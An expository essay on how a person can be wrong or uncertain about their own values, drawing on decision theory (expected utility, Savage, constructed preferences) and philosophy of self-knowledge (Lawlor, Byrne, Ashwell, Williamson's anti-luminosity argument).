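# Error and Uncertainty about One's Own Values in Rational Choice

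## What it means to be wrong about one's own values

People sometimes say that they thought they wanted something and turned out to be wrong. This fits poorly with the usual theory of rational choice, which takes an agent's goals as given and covers only how to act on them. In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and chooses between actions, though most of the examples are people. An agent's values, or final goals, are the things it wants for their own sake.

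Krista Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young woman, Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and hears the words "have another" in her head. She cannot tell whether they are an instruction, a question or something else. Later, putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance reveals a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. All of this suggests that she wants another child. But in one version of the story she then notices that every child she imagines is just like the one she has, and she catches herself in a fantasy of freezing him in time. She wants "this one all over again", not a second child.

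Katherine could weigh money, sleep and her career and decide whether to try for a baby. That would settle what she will pursue but not what she wants, which Lawlor treats as a separate question. Katherine may well feel that this question already has an answer and that finding it matters a great deal. If it does have an answer, she can get it wrong. Lawlor thinks people often find such answers by inferring the desire that best explains their own promptings. Other philosophers think Katherine would be making up her mind, not discovering a desire she already had.

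Wanting something is different from believing that one wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea: she tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges tea a good idea. The thought "I want tea" is separate from these states, and either can occur without the other. In *Indeterminate preferences*, Peterson writes that decision theorists commonly assume that an agent who has a preference knows that she has it and is disposed to act on it, and argues that this assumption is dubious.

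### Four mistakes that sound alike

Someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but I was wrong" may be reporting any of several different mistakes. In the strict sense, a person is wrong about her own values when she has a false belief about what she wants for its own sake. For example, a law student may believe that she wants to practise law for its own sake, when in fact she wants her father to think well of her and would drop law without regret if he came to admire her for something else.

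A man who drinks wine at bedtime to sleep better, but wakes at three because of it, has made an error about means. He knows what he wants. Katherine's case is harder to classify. If she wanted her son's infancy back all along and thought a second baby would provide it, she misjudged a means. She was wrong about her values only if she believed that she wanted a second child for its own sake.

People can also be wrong about how much they will enjoy something. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reports an experiment in which college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. A student could make this error and still be right that she wanted to be happy.

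Some psychologists would not draw this distinction. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2006) defines wanting as "a prediction of liking", so to want a doughnut is to expect that eating it will make one feel better. On that definition, a bad forecast is already a mistake in wanting, and the law student's mistake would be only a wrong guess about how a legal career will make her feel. The definition works well for doughnuts but less well for a parent who wants her children to prosper after her death, since she will not be alive to like it. That seems reason enough to keep the two mistakes separate.

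Finally, a person can want something that is not worth wanting. Bruckner's *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016) collects the standard examples of John Rawls's man who wants to count the blades of grass in park squares and Elizabeth Anscombe's desire for a saucer of mud. The grass-counter may know himself very well, so anyone who calls him wrong is criticizing the desire itself, and that criticism is open to dispute. Bruckner argues that satisfying such a desire makes the man's life go better, provided he can explain what is desirable about its object. On the instrumental view of rationality, which philosophers trace to David Hume, reason guides the choice of means, and a goal cannot itself be irrational.

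### What people say and what they choose

Other people cannot inspect a person's values directly, so they usually start from preferences, which are rankings of options. An agent's stated preferences are the ones it says it has, and its revealed preferences are the ones that best fit its choices. The two often conflict, as when someone says she prefers the opera to television but stays home watching television evening after evening.

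Many economists take preference to be only a pattern in choices or in dispositions to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgment that explains the choices. Even on the economists' view, where whatever an agent picks is what she prefers, she can be wrong about her preferences, because her belief about the pattern can be false, as the opera-lover's is. Schulz (2020) points out in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* that people can also be unsure how they would choose, and so unsure of their preferences even on this view.

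Neither what people say nor what they do fully reveals their values. The law student says she prefers law to teaching and enrols in law school, but she is still wrong about what she wants for its own sake.

### The standard model of choice

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent who has credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) and a utility function (numbers representing the agent's preferences).

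The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a choice between three holidays to show where utility numbers come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how far apart they are for her, we offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this procedure works for any agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Her preferences must also respond to probabilities without sudden jumps, and her choice between two lotteries must not depend on what they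 have in common. Such an agent ranks lotteries as if she were computing their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Now suppose the traveller can buy either a safe ticket to Bangkok or a ticket to Cardiff with a change of planes in Amsterdam. Her credence that the second flight will leave is 0.8, and if it doesn't, she will spend her holiday in Amsterdam. The Cardiff ticket then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is higher than Bangkok's 0.75, so she should buy it.

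Before she pays, the airline posts a strike warning. Such warnings come before 60% of the flights that fail and 30% of the flights that go ahead. Bayesian updating is the rule for absorbing news of this kind: multiply the old credence in a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. Here that gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67.

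The Cardiff ticket is now worth about 0.67, less than Bangkok, and she should switch.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5. The expected utility of the Cardiff ticket is then 4.2 before the warning and about 3.67 after it, compared with 4 for Bangkok, so she makes the same choices as before. Her choices must stay the same because the probabilities of an option's outcomes add up to one, so the rescaling also multiplies every option's expected utility by 4 and adds 1, which preserves their order. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would work as well, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

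The rescaling preserves only ratios of differences in utility. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales, but there is no fact about how much utility Bangkok has in itself. Two travellers could have the same preferences over every lottery even if one thinks Cardiff is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad option.

### No belief about the utilities

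The traveller revised a credence, but her utility of 0.75 for Bangkok stayed fixed, and nothing she could learn within the model would change it. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) complained in *Adaptive Utility* that decision theory, as usually developed, provides for changing probabilities in light of new information but not for changing utilities. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, find the same presumption in the standard arguments for maximising expected utility, which all start from an agent with stable values that a single utility function can represent, up to rescaling.

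The obvious repair, adding the traveller's own tastes to the list of things she is unsure about, is difficult in the best-known version of the theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separates states of the world, to which the agent assigns credences, from outcomes, to which she assigns utilities. One of his axioms requires her to rank the outcomes in the same order whichever state is actual. A state such as "I like Amsterdam better than Bangkok" breaks that axiom, since learning that she is in it would reverse her ranking.

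A modeller can save the axiom by including the traveller's tastes in the outcomes, so that "Bangkok, and it suits me" and "Bangkok, and it doesn't" count as two different outcomes. But then she needs a utility for each, and those utilities are fixed in the model. However many times the modeller repeats this step, the model will still contain some utilities about which she has no beliefs, true or false.

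None of this proves that an agent cannot be mistaken about its values. A modeller may leave such mistakes out because they do not exist or because the model has no use for them.

### Value uncertainty and its neighbours

Value uncertainty is being unsure what one's own values are or how strong they are. Empirical uncertainty is being unsure what the world is like or what an action will cause. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine removing all the empirical doubt. Suppose Katherine had a full and accurate account of what life with a second child would be like. If she still wondered whether she wanted that life for its own sake, or whether she wanted it more than her current life, her remaining doubt would be about her values.

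Slow change can make it hard to know one's own preferences. Schulz considers preferences that shift too gradually for the person to notice. Somebody who clearly preferred the city at thirty and clearly prefers the country at fifty has probably passed through a period when it was sensible to be unsure which they preferred.

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct, not about what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes it from doubt about morally relevant facts, and an example it takes from Frank Jackson shows why the distinction is needed. Jill, a physician, can give her patient one of three drugs. The first will probably relieve his skin complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Her uncertainty is empirical,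 even though a life is at stake. She would be morally uncertain if she knew exactly what each drug did but doubted, say, whether it is ever permissible to kill one patient to save five. There is some evidence that lay people also make this distinction. In a dissertation on the psychology of moral uncertainty, Theisen found two dimensions in people's uncertainty about complex moral cases that closely track the empirical and the normative. That finding does not show whether people also distinguish doubt about what is right from doubt about what they want.

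Katherine might wonder whether it is right to have another child, but no answer to that question would settle whether she wants one. The two doubts overlap for a person who wants, for its own sake, to do whatever is right. Such a person can be certain that she values doing what is right and still have no idea what that requires of her.

Doubt about one's future values is different from doubt about one's present values. Katherine may be sure that she does not want another child now and unsure whether she will want one in five years. If she later wants one, that will not show that her earlier belief was false. Many people who say "I thought I wanted that, but I was wrong" may in fact have wanted it and then stopped wanting it.

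Carelessness could explain many of the remaining mistakes, since people forget things, flatter themselves and settle for the first answer that brings relief. It is much less clear whether an agent that updates every credence by Bayes' rule and always maximizes expected utility can have a false belief about its own values. If it suspects that it might, should it weight each possibility by its probability, as the traveller does with her doubt about the connecting flight? Schulz argues that it should, and that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in a decision as uncertainty about worldly facts. But the traveller could compare Cardiff with Amsterdam on a single scale, while an agent unsure which of two utility functions is its own has two scales, and multiplying either function by four would not change which choices maximize it.

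## Whether there is a fact about what a person wants

For Katherine to be wrong in thinking that she wants a second child, there must be a fact about what she wants. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what kind of fact that would be, and some doubt that there always is one. At least five accounts of wanting are in use, and what would count as a mistake is different under each.

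### Utility as a summary of choices

The traveller's utilities for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam came from her preferences among lotteries. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* distinguishes two views of such numbers. Realists take utility to be a psychological quantity, such as the strength of a desire, while constructivists take it to be a convenient way to write down a pattern of preferences. Savage presented his theory in the constructivist way, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is naturally read the same way. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, a person's wants are a summary of what she does and would do.

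The best argument for this view concerns a goal that drives everything a person does. Suppose a man says that he cares about his friends and not about money, but he betrays a friend whenever he can make money by it, in private as well as in public, and would do so in any situation anyone could devise. Money is his goal, because it is hard to see what his concern for his friends could amount to if it would never change any of his choices.

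On this view the man's belief about himself is false. Even someone who pays attention to her own behaviour can be unsure or wrong about her preferences, although on this view nothing is hidden behind her choices. As Schulz noted, she can be unsure how she would choose in a situation she has never faced. A woman whose brother is healthy may not know whether she would give him a kidney. If she believes she would but would in fact refuse, she is wrong about her preferences even though nothing she has ever done contradicts her belief. The law student's past choices, likewise, look just like those of someone who loves the law.

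It is harder to work back from choices to wants, because a choice depends on what the person believes as well as on what she wants. Thoma points out that the representation theorems show only that someone with orderly preferences *can* be represented as maximizing expected utility. Other representations may fit the same preferences, and the theorems do not single out the one that matches her actual beliefs and desires. Some preferences could not show up in any choice. The philosopher John Broome's example is a preference between an orange and an apple-when-the-alternative-is-a-banana. Nobody can face that choice, because if the orange were on offer, the alternative to the apple would be the orange and not a banana. On the constructivist reading, a person whose preferences run in a circle has no utility function, so there is none for her to be mistaken about.

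### Wants as causes of choices

Most people would say that Katherine's desire, if she has one, is a state of mind that makes her linger over the baby clothes and might one day make her try for a baby. This account easily explains error, because a belief about a cause can be false, as a diagnosis can. Lawlor accepts that people who infer a desire from their promptings sometimes name the wrong cause. A realist can also say that a person regularly fails to choose what she wants most, which makes no sense if her wants are just a summary of her choices.

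John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, defend a related but unusual view in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024). They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still discover a scratch on the squirgle and predict that it will be there later, because the most compact description of the images is that they all show one object. They think a person's values are real in the same sense. The reward signals that reach her brain correspond to the images, and she can treat them as evidence about her values. On their view, her values are the consistent valuation that most compactly describes those signals. They are therefore different from what she says, chooses, feels at any one moment, or believes her values to be.

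This gives a clear account of error. Someone may think he values power even when pursuing it harms other people, and then find himself far more squeamish about harming them than he expected. If he would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, his values stayed the same and his belief about them was wrong. If his reward signals had followed one pattern for years and then another, as Wentworth and Lorell think can happen with ageing or pregnancy, his values changed.

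This view is closer to constructivism about utility than to the ordinary causal picture, because it too treats values as a summary of data, though the data are now inside the head. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, it also depends on the empirical claim that some consistent valuation compresses a person's reward signals well; if none does, her beliefs about her values are not about anything. One commenter on the essay raised the case of rats, which normally find strong salt unpleasant but find it rewarding when their bodies lack salt, and asked whether their values change or they valued a stable body all along. According to the discussion, that depends on which description compresses the rewards better. This is sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone would make the comparison for a living person, and two descriptions might do equally well.

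Drugs raise a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose screen has half turned blue: the viewer should conclude that the set is faulty, not that the object it shows has changed. But another commenter objected that some people say they like the drug and think it's great. Whether someone dismisses the rush as interference seems to depend on whether she likes the idea of taking the drug. In that case, what counts as evidence about her values depends on attitudes she already has.

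### Values in the way options are divided

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that a person's values lie partly in which possibilities she considers. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sees no point in keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings and choices fit her new outlook. But she still asks "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still thinks of a day as starting at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might well eat something different.

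Aronowitz works with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program (or, on some theories, a brain) learns from numerical rewards how to act. Such a learner cannot plan over every detail of the world, so it divides the world into a manageable set of situations and actions, called a state space. An engineer who builds a robot for a hedge maze can derive the best state space from the robot's goal. For each state space, she calculates the expected utility of the best plan it allows and subtracts a penalty for the computation it requires, then picks the one with the highest result. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to find the exit does not. An observer could therefore guess much about each robot's goal from its state space, but the state space would merely reflect the goal.

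Human state spaces also have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French, unlike German, tends to use a new verb when a moving figure changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely to press the key at those moments. Masha's categories, by contrast, come from values she has since given up. Aronowitz concludes that such divisions are part of what a person values. Masha is ambivalent, and she could become consistent either by dropping the old question or by caring about the rule again.

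There is evidence that people's categories do not simply follow from their current goals, but less evidence that the categories are themselves values. The French speakers presumably do not care about changes of direction, and Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive in the way people divide their options. Still, if Aronowitz is right, Masha's sincere statement that she no longer cares about mixing meat and dairy is at best half true, and she could examine her feelings for a long time without finding that out. The argument depends on limits of memory and computation, and Aronowitz says it does not extend to ideal agents.

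### Judgments that make themselves true

Other philosophers think that wanting something and believing that one wants it are much more closely connected, at least in a rational person. Lawlor discusses three. Charles Taylor holds that people partly create their emotions, and the desires that go with them, by interpreting them, although the interpretation has to feel right. Sydney Shoemaker holds that anyone who is rational and grasps the relevant concepts will say yes to "Do you want X?" if they would say yes to "Shall I give you X?" Richard Moran thinks that a person normally answers "Do I want this?" by considering whether it is worth wanting and making up her mind.

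These views leave little room for error. On Shoemaker's view, a person who doesn't know of her own desire is less than fully rational or lacks the concept of desire. On Moran's view, she can have a desire she hasn't endorsed, and she might learn from a therapist that she wants revenge. But if she sees no reason for revenge, she will know about this desire only in the way she could know about someone else's. Ordinarily, a person who doesn't know what she wants hasn't decided yet.

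Lawlor objects that the search is not like this, since Katherine feels that there is already an answer to find. If someone could ask her "Shall I give you another child?", being rational would not be enough for her to know what to reply. She would have to notice how she reacted to the idea. Lawlor also thinks that Moran conflates the question of what to want with the question of what one wants. Katherine might decide that a second child would be a bad idea and still want one, or try to have a second child and realize that she doesn't want one.

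The second objection is stronger than the first, because an answer can feel like a discovery even when the person is helping to create it. Baker (2017), in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, gives an account of how this could happen. He starts from the claim that the strength of a person's desire for something depends both on how strongly it moves her to act and on how intensely she feels about it. One can be strong while the other is weak. A woman would be delighted to find her office clean but won't clean it. She would get only slight pleasure from another coffee, yet she walks through the rain to buy one. Baker has no clear intuition about which she wants more, and he suspects such cases are common, since nothing settles how much weight motivation should get relative to feeling.

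Baker compares this to a gap in the law, using an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule bans vehicles from a park, and a judge has to decide whether it covers skateboards. Police and other judges will follow her ruling, and that makes it law, even if she believes she is only reporting what the law already requires. Similarly, a man in a record shop who concludes that he wants a CD more than his fifteen dollars will tend to plan accordingly and resist second thoughts. Those tendencies are part of wanting the CD more, so his conclusion helps make itself true. Baker grants that the man will feel as if he has found something out, and says the account predicts this.

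This process works only where the earlier facts leave the matter open. If the man already wants to keep his money more, his belief that he wants the CD is false at first, and it may never influence him enough to become true. To settle an open question this way, a person has to believe that her evidence favours one answer when it doesn't. A perfectly rational agent, believing only what its evidence supported, would therefore remain undecided. Baker accepts that the belief is irrational for someone who knows how indeterminate her desires are, but replies that people can believe irrationally.

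### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Some psychologists go further and argue that people often have no settled preference until a question prompts them to produce one. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | +$3.95 |
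| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | +$3.94 |

Many people who chose the safer of two bets also set a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result in 1979 but reproduced it. Slovic later argued, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), that people assemble an answer from whatever the question makes prominent. Asking for a price draws attention to the $16 prize, while asking for a choice draws attention to the odds.

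If that is right, someone who says she prefers the safer bet has not misreported an earlier preference, because she had none. She could still be wrong if she believes she had a definite preference all along.

The experiment does not quite prove that people have no real preference between the bets. Prices might distort a preference that choices reveal, or the other way round. But anyone who claims this needs an independent reason to trust one method over the other, and it is not obvious what that reason would be for bets of nearly equal value. The result also does not extend to every preference, since almost everyone prefers $100 to $10 no matter how an experimenter asks.

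People also have gaps in their preferences outside experiments. Thoma gives the example of a lifelong resident of Germany who has never considered whether she would prefer Nebraska or Wyoming. In a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man has thought hard about whether to look after his sick mother or join the French Resistance, and he may still have no preference, because the two options serve values that he cannot weigh against each other. Decision theorists often handle such gaps by requiring only that a person's preferences could be filled in consistently. There are usually many ways to fill them in, each with its own utility function. If the young man asks which of these functions is really his, the question has no answer. This differs from not knowing the answer, and the difference matters a lot if he means to assign a probability to each function.

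### What a fully informed self would want

On the last account, a person's real values are what she would want if she knew everything relevant and could imagine it vividly. Peter Railton (1986) described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who understood his condition would want him to drink clear fluids instead, and Railton took drinking them to be what is good for him. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), counted something as a value if people would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

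These are theories of what is good, valuable or reasonable, and none was meant to describe what people currently want. But if a person's "real" values are what they would want if they were better informed, people can be wrong about their values and often are. Lonnie can be fully aware of his craving and still be wrong about what his informed self would want. Even careful introspection would not prevent this mistake, because the mistake is about how his desires would change if he learned more.

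Two objections challenge the appeal to an informed self. David Sobel (1994) argued that some ways of living can be fully understood only by people who do not know the alternatives. Part of what it is like to grow up in a strict Amish community is having little idea of life outside it. Someone who already knew every other life from the inside could not have that experience, and if she forgot those lives in order to have it, she could no longer compare it with them. Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the informed self's wishes would have any authority, even if such a self could exist. To absorb all that information, Katherine might have to change so much that she would have little reason to care what the resulting person wanted.

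A further difficulty is that this account explains wanting in terms of what the informed self would *want*, without saying what that wanting consists in. It could be a disposition to choose, a mental cause, or something the informed self settles by making up her mind. Each possibility raises the earlier questions about error again.

### Changes too slow to notice

Schulz's argument from gradual change adapts one that the philosopher Timothy Williamson made in 2000 against the idea that people always have access to their own states of mind. It does not begin from a dispute about the nature of desire. Johnson (2021) summarizes Williamson's example in *Disjunctive Luminosity*. A person feels freezing cold at dawn and slowly warms up until she feels hot at noon. She pays attention to how cold she feels throughout the morning, but the warming is so slow that she notices no change from one millisecond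 to the next. Williamson argues that at some point she must feel cold without being in a position to know it.

The same reasoning applies to the person who preferred the city at thirty and prefers the country at fifty. Suppose she asks herself every day between those ages which she prefers, and we number the days from 0 to about 7,300.

1. On day 0 she prefers the city.
2. Whenever she prefers the city, she knows that she does. (This is the assumption to test.)
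3. If she knows on one day that she prefers the city, then she still prefers it the next day.
4. From 2 and 3, if she prefers the city on one day, she prefers it the next day too.
5. Applying step 4 about 7,300 times, she still prefers the city at fifty, which is false.

Step 3 rests on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. Her feelings barely change from one day to the next, so if she believes on Monday that she prefers the city, she will be nearly as confident on Tuesday. If her preference had flipped by Tuesday, her Monday belief would have been only narrowly right, which seems too lucky to count as knowledge. Anyone who accepts step 3 has to give up step 2 and accept that on some days she prefers the city without knowing it.

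Schulz needs only a weaker conclusion, which is easier to defend, that at some point it is reasonable for her to be uncertain about what she prefers. He intends this to cover preferences for things wanted for their own sake. Suppose her credence that she prefers the city falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over the twenty years and never changes by more than 0.01 in a day. Then on at least one day it is between 0.495 and 0.505. Her credence could skip that range only by jumping, and a jump would be hard to justify because her evidence changes so little from day to day.

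Critics have mostly attacked step 3. Some think it relies on the same trick as the puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Amia Srinivasan's *Are We Luminous?* (2015) defends the step against them. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that Williamson's argument works only if a state of mind and the person's belief about it can be completely independent of each other even after ideal reflection, which defenders of self-knowledge deny. Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, argues that if feelings and beliefs about them are connected in the right way, a person can always know how she feels, even by the demanding standard for knowledge that Williamson's supporters use. One can reject Williamson's argument without believing that self-knowledge is perfect. Murali Ramachandran's *Anti-luminosity* rejects it but offers a separate refutation of the claim that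 people always know whether they feel cold.

Berker's objection is most convincing for sensations, because it is hard to imagine a pain that has nothing to do with how it seems to the person in pain. A person's preference for the city over the country involves much more than a feeling, including which job offers she would take and what she would miss, so her beliefs about it can be wrong in more ways. A follower of Shoemaker would disagree, and the argument from gradual change will not persuade him, since he rejects step 3 for the same reason he accepts step 2. Schulz also notes that Berker seems to allow for uncertainty, which is all Schulz requires.

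In 2002, Keith DeRose proposed as a compromise that people may be unable to tell whether a concept applies in borderline cases and still be able to tell in clear ones. On that view, the woman can know what she prefers at thirty and at fifty, and is unable to tell only somewhere in between. A mistake there would do her little harm, because when her preference is about to change, the city and the country are worth nearly the same to her. The harm grows if she stops reconsidering her preference. She may still call herself a city person at fifty because she last considered the matter at thirty, even though she could have corrected the mistake long before with a day's honest thought.

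## How people find out what they want and where they go wrong

A woman who still mistakenly calls herself a city person at fifty could correct her mistake by thinking about it in either of two ways. She could compare the city with the country and ask which would be good to live in. Or she could notice what she daydreams about and what she misses, and ask what explains it. Philosophers have worked out both methods in enough detail to show where each can fail.

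### Looking at the option

The first method began as an account of how people know their own beliefs. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that a person answers "Do you think there will be a third world war?" by thinking about the world, not about her own mind. Alex Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p, where p is any statement. There are many facts that a given person doesn't believe, but the rule still leads to a true conclusion because nobody can reason from a statement without believing it. Even a man who thinks it is raining when the rain stopped an hour ago would correctly conclude that he believes it is raining.

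Byrne thinks people can find out what they want by answering a question about the world. Several philosophers thought this was impossible because they saw no such question that could replace "Do I want this?" When a companion offers Byrne a choice between a distant sushi bar and an Indian restaurant just over the road, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey. So he first considers the rule "If φing is the best option, believe that you want to φ", where φ is any action.

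He rejects this version for two reasons. First, suppose he would be delighted to eat at either place but slightly prefers the Indian restaurant. He knows that he also wants to go to the sushi bar, but he couldn't have learned this by following the rule. Second, suppose he dislikes both cuisines and finds his companion boring, but the companion would take offence if he cancelled and would refuse to publish his poetry. The Indian restaurant is then the best of his bad options. Under the rule, he should conclude that he wants to go there, but he would deny wanting to.

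Byrne's final rule replaces "best" with "desirable": "If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ." A desirable option, in the dictionary sense he uses, has qualities that make people want things, such as being pleasant or delicious. The sushi bar is desirable even though it comes second to the Indian restaurant. If the Indian restaurant were closed, he would happily go to the sushi bar without looking for a third choice. Dinner with the bore isn't desirable, even though it is the best option.

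The rule of inferring what one wants from what is desirable would be useless if "desirable" just meant "wanted by me", since a person would have to know what he wanted before he could apply it. Byrne replies that people seldom count their own wants among the attractions of an option. Someone deciding whether to join a discussion down the hall wonders whether the others will admire his remarks or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join. He may well take into account that he likes Indian food when choosing what to eat, but liking something is different from wanting it, since a person can want broccoli for her health without liking it.

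The fact that an option is desirable is poor evidence that a person wants it. Byrne imagines an office worker, Pam, who would do well to walk the three miles to work tomorrow, because she would avoid a traffic jam and earn a promotion for her foresight. She knows none of this and wants only to drive. Byrne still considers it fairly reliable to infer that one wants an option from the premise that it is desirable. Pam can use that premise only for options she believes to be desirable, and people tend to want such options, whether or not their beliefs are right. The inference can fail because people don't always want what they believe to be desirable. The equivalent inference about belief is guaranteed to be correct, because a person who uses a premise already believes it.

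Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends the method but concedes that Byrne does little more than assert this tendency. He suggests that wants and evaluations usually agree because they often share a cause. For example, his interest in puzzles about personal identity makes him both want to watch the television series *Severance* tonight and judge that watching it would be good. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that wants and evaluations will disagree when something affects only one of them, as a low mood or a doctor's advice might.

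### The man on the sofa

Byrne gives an exception himself. He imagines lying on a sofa, miserable, and knowing that a bike ride by the river would be good. The sun is out, and the exercise and scenery would cheer him up. Yet he doesn't want to go, and he has no stronger desire to stay where he is, because he doesn't care either way.

If he applied the rule he would falsely conclude that he wants to go cycling. But he draws no such conclusion, and it is quite clear to him that he doesn't want to go. So something must block the rule. His belief that he won't go can't be what blocks it, since people often want things they know they won't do. (Byrne would love to read a certain book this evening but doesn't have it with him.) Intending to do something else is not enough either, because a diner who has settled on the Indian restaurant can still believe that he wants sushi. Byrne's answer is that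 the man holds three beliefs together:

1. He intends to stay on the sofa.
2. He can't both stay there and go cycling.
3. Staying there is neither desirable nor better overall than cycling.

The bicycle is right there and the sofa has nothing to recommend it. If he wanted to go, he would be going.

Lauren Ashwell thinks the exceptions are more common and more varied than this. In *Knowing Our Desires* she distinguishes two kinds. One is "desire-free valuing", as when a person judges that exercise is valuable but knows that she doesn't want to do any. The other is "valuing-free desiring", as when she knows that she wants another drink but judges that it would be a bad idea.

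The rule could cover the extra drink if an option counted as valuable whenever it was good in some respect, since wine tastes good. Ashwell replies that this makes the other problem worse, because more options would then count as valuable without being wanted. Burning her family photographs would be good in one respect, since it would keep her warm on a cold night, but she has no desire to do it. Byrne can answer that an option must be desirable overall, not just in some respect. But the extra drink may not be desirable overall, and then the rule doesn't explain how the drinker knows that she wants it.

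Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, also argues against the three-part block. If the sofa is comfortable, staying there has quite a lot going for it, so the third belief is false and the block no longer applies. The rule should then lead the man to think he wants to go cycling, but he may still know that he doesn't. In her other example, which doesn't involve laziness, she judges that having children in a loving, supportive home is valuable but currently finds in herself no desire to have any. The childless life she intends to lead also seems good to her, and she does want that.

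She adds that the block gets the order wrong. If the sofa has nothing to recommend it, the only reason the man could give for staying is that he doesn't feel like cycling. So he would have to know what he wants before forming the intention that was supposed to reveal it. Her argument seems right for someone who deliberates and decides to stay, but less convincing for someone who never decides and just notices after a while that he isn't getting up.

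According to Roche, Byrne later replied that cycling can have many attractive features and one unattractive feature, such as being tiring, that outweighs them all. The man on the sofa would then not judge cycling desirable. That may be true in many cases like his, but it does not help with someone who has weighed everything and still thinks the option desirable, yet isn't moved by it. Roche allows that she could find out what she wants in other ways, including by inference from her behaviour and feelings. He says the same of Sinclair, a smoker who has resolved to quit and judges that a cigarette would be bad for him, but who keeps checking his watch before the break and glancing at the purse where a colleague keeps her cigarettes. Perhaps Sinclair has only an urge rather than a desire, but if he does want a cigarette, he can learn it from this evidence. The reply is sensible, though it leaves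 the hardest cases to a method other than judging what is desirable.

Ashwell instead suggests that people learn what they want from how good things look to them, rather than from their judgments of value. Her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable and she believes it, but flossing doesn't look attractive to her. A hobby she once loved may no longer look attractive either, although she still believes it is worthwhile. An extra glass of wine still looks good after she has judged it a mistake, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after one has measured them. People can learn their wants from these appearances, probably because wanting something makes it look good to them.

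*Knowing Our Desires* raises two problems even for the idea that people read their desires off features that seem to belong to objects. First, a thing's appeal seems to go with liking it, and there is some evidence that separate brain systems handle liking and motivation, so something could look delightful to a person who feels no pull towards it. Second, if small children read their desires off objects in this way, they should assume that everyone wants what they want. Yet by about two and a half they recognize that people want different things, earlier than they recognize that people can hold different beliefs. The paper concludes that to know what we want, we have to "keep one eye on ourselves" as well as on the object.

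### Inferring the cause of a feeling

Lawlor describes Katherine, who tries to find out whether she wants a second child by observing herself. Katherine treats her memories, her pangs and the words in her head as effects and looks for their cause. For example, she asks what makes her keep coming back to baby clothes, rather than whether it would be reasonable to dwell on them.

Her first answer is provisional. She says to herself, "I think I want another child," and sees whether that still seems right. She may feel at ease, or she may think "No, that's not it" and go over the same images again. In that case she can collect more evidence by imagining the newborn's cries and the night feedings, noticing that she enjoys lingering over the scene, and recalling later in the day how it felt. She can also act for a while as if the answer were true, for instance by keeping the old baby clothes for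 now instead of giving them to charity.

Lawlor thinks two signs suggest that Katherine has found the right answer. The first is that the desire explains why her mind has been so full of these images. The second is that the images change once she has named the desire. Her pangs of envy stop, she begins to feel hope or exhilaration, and she asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?"

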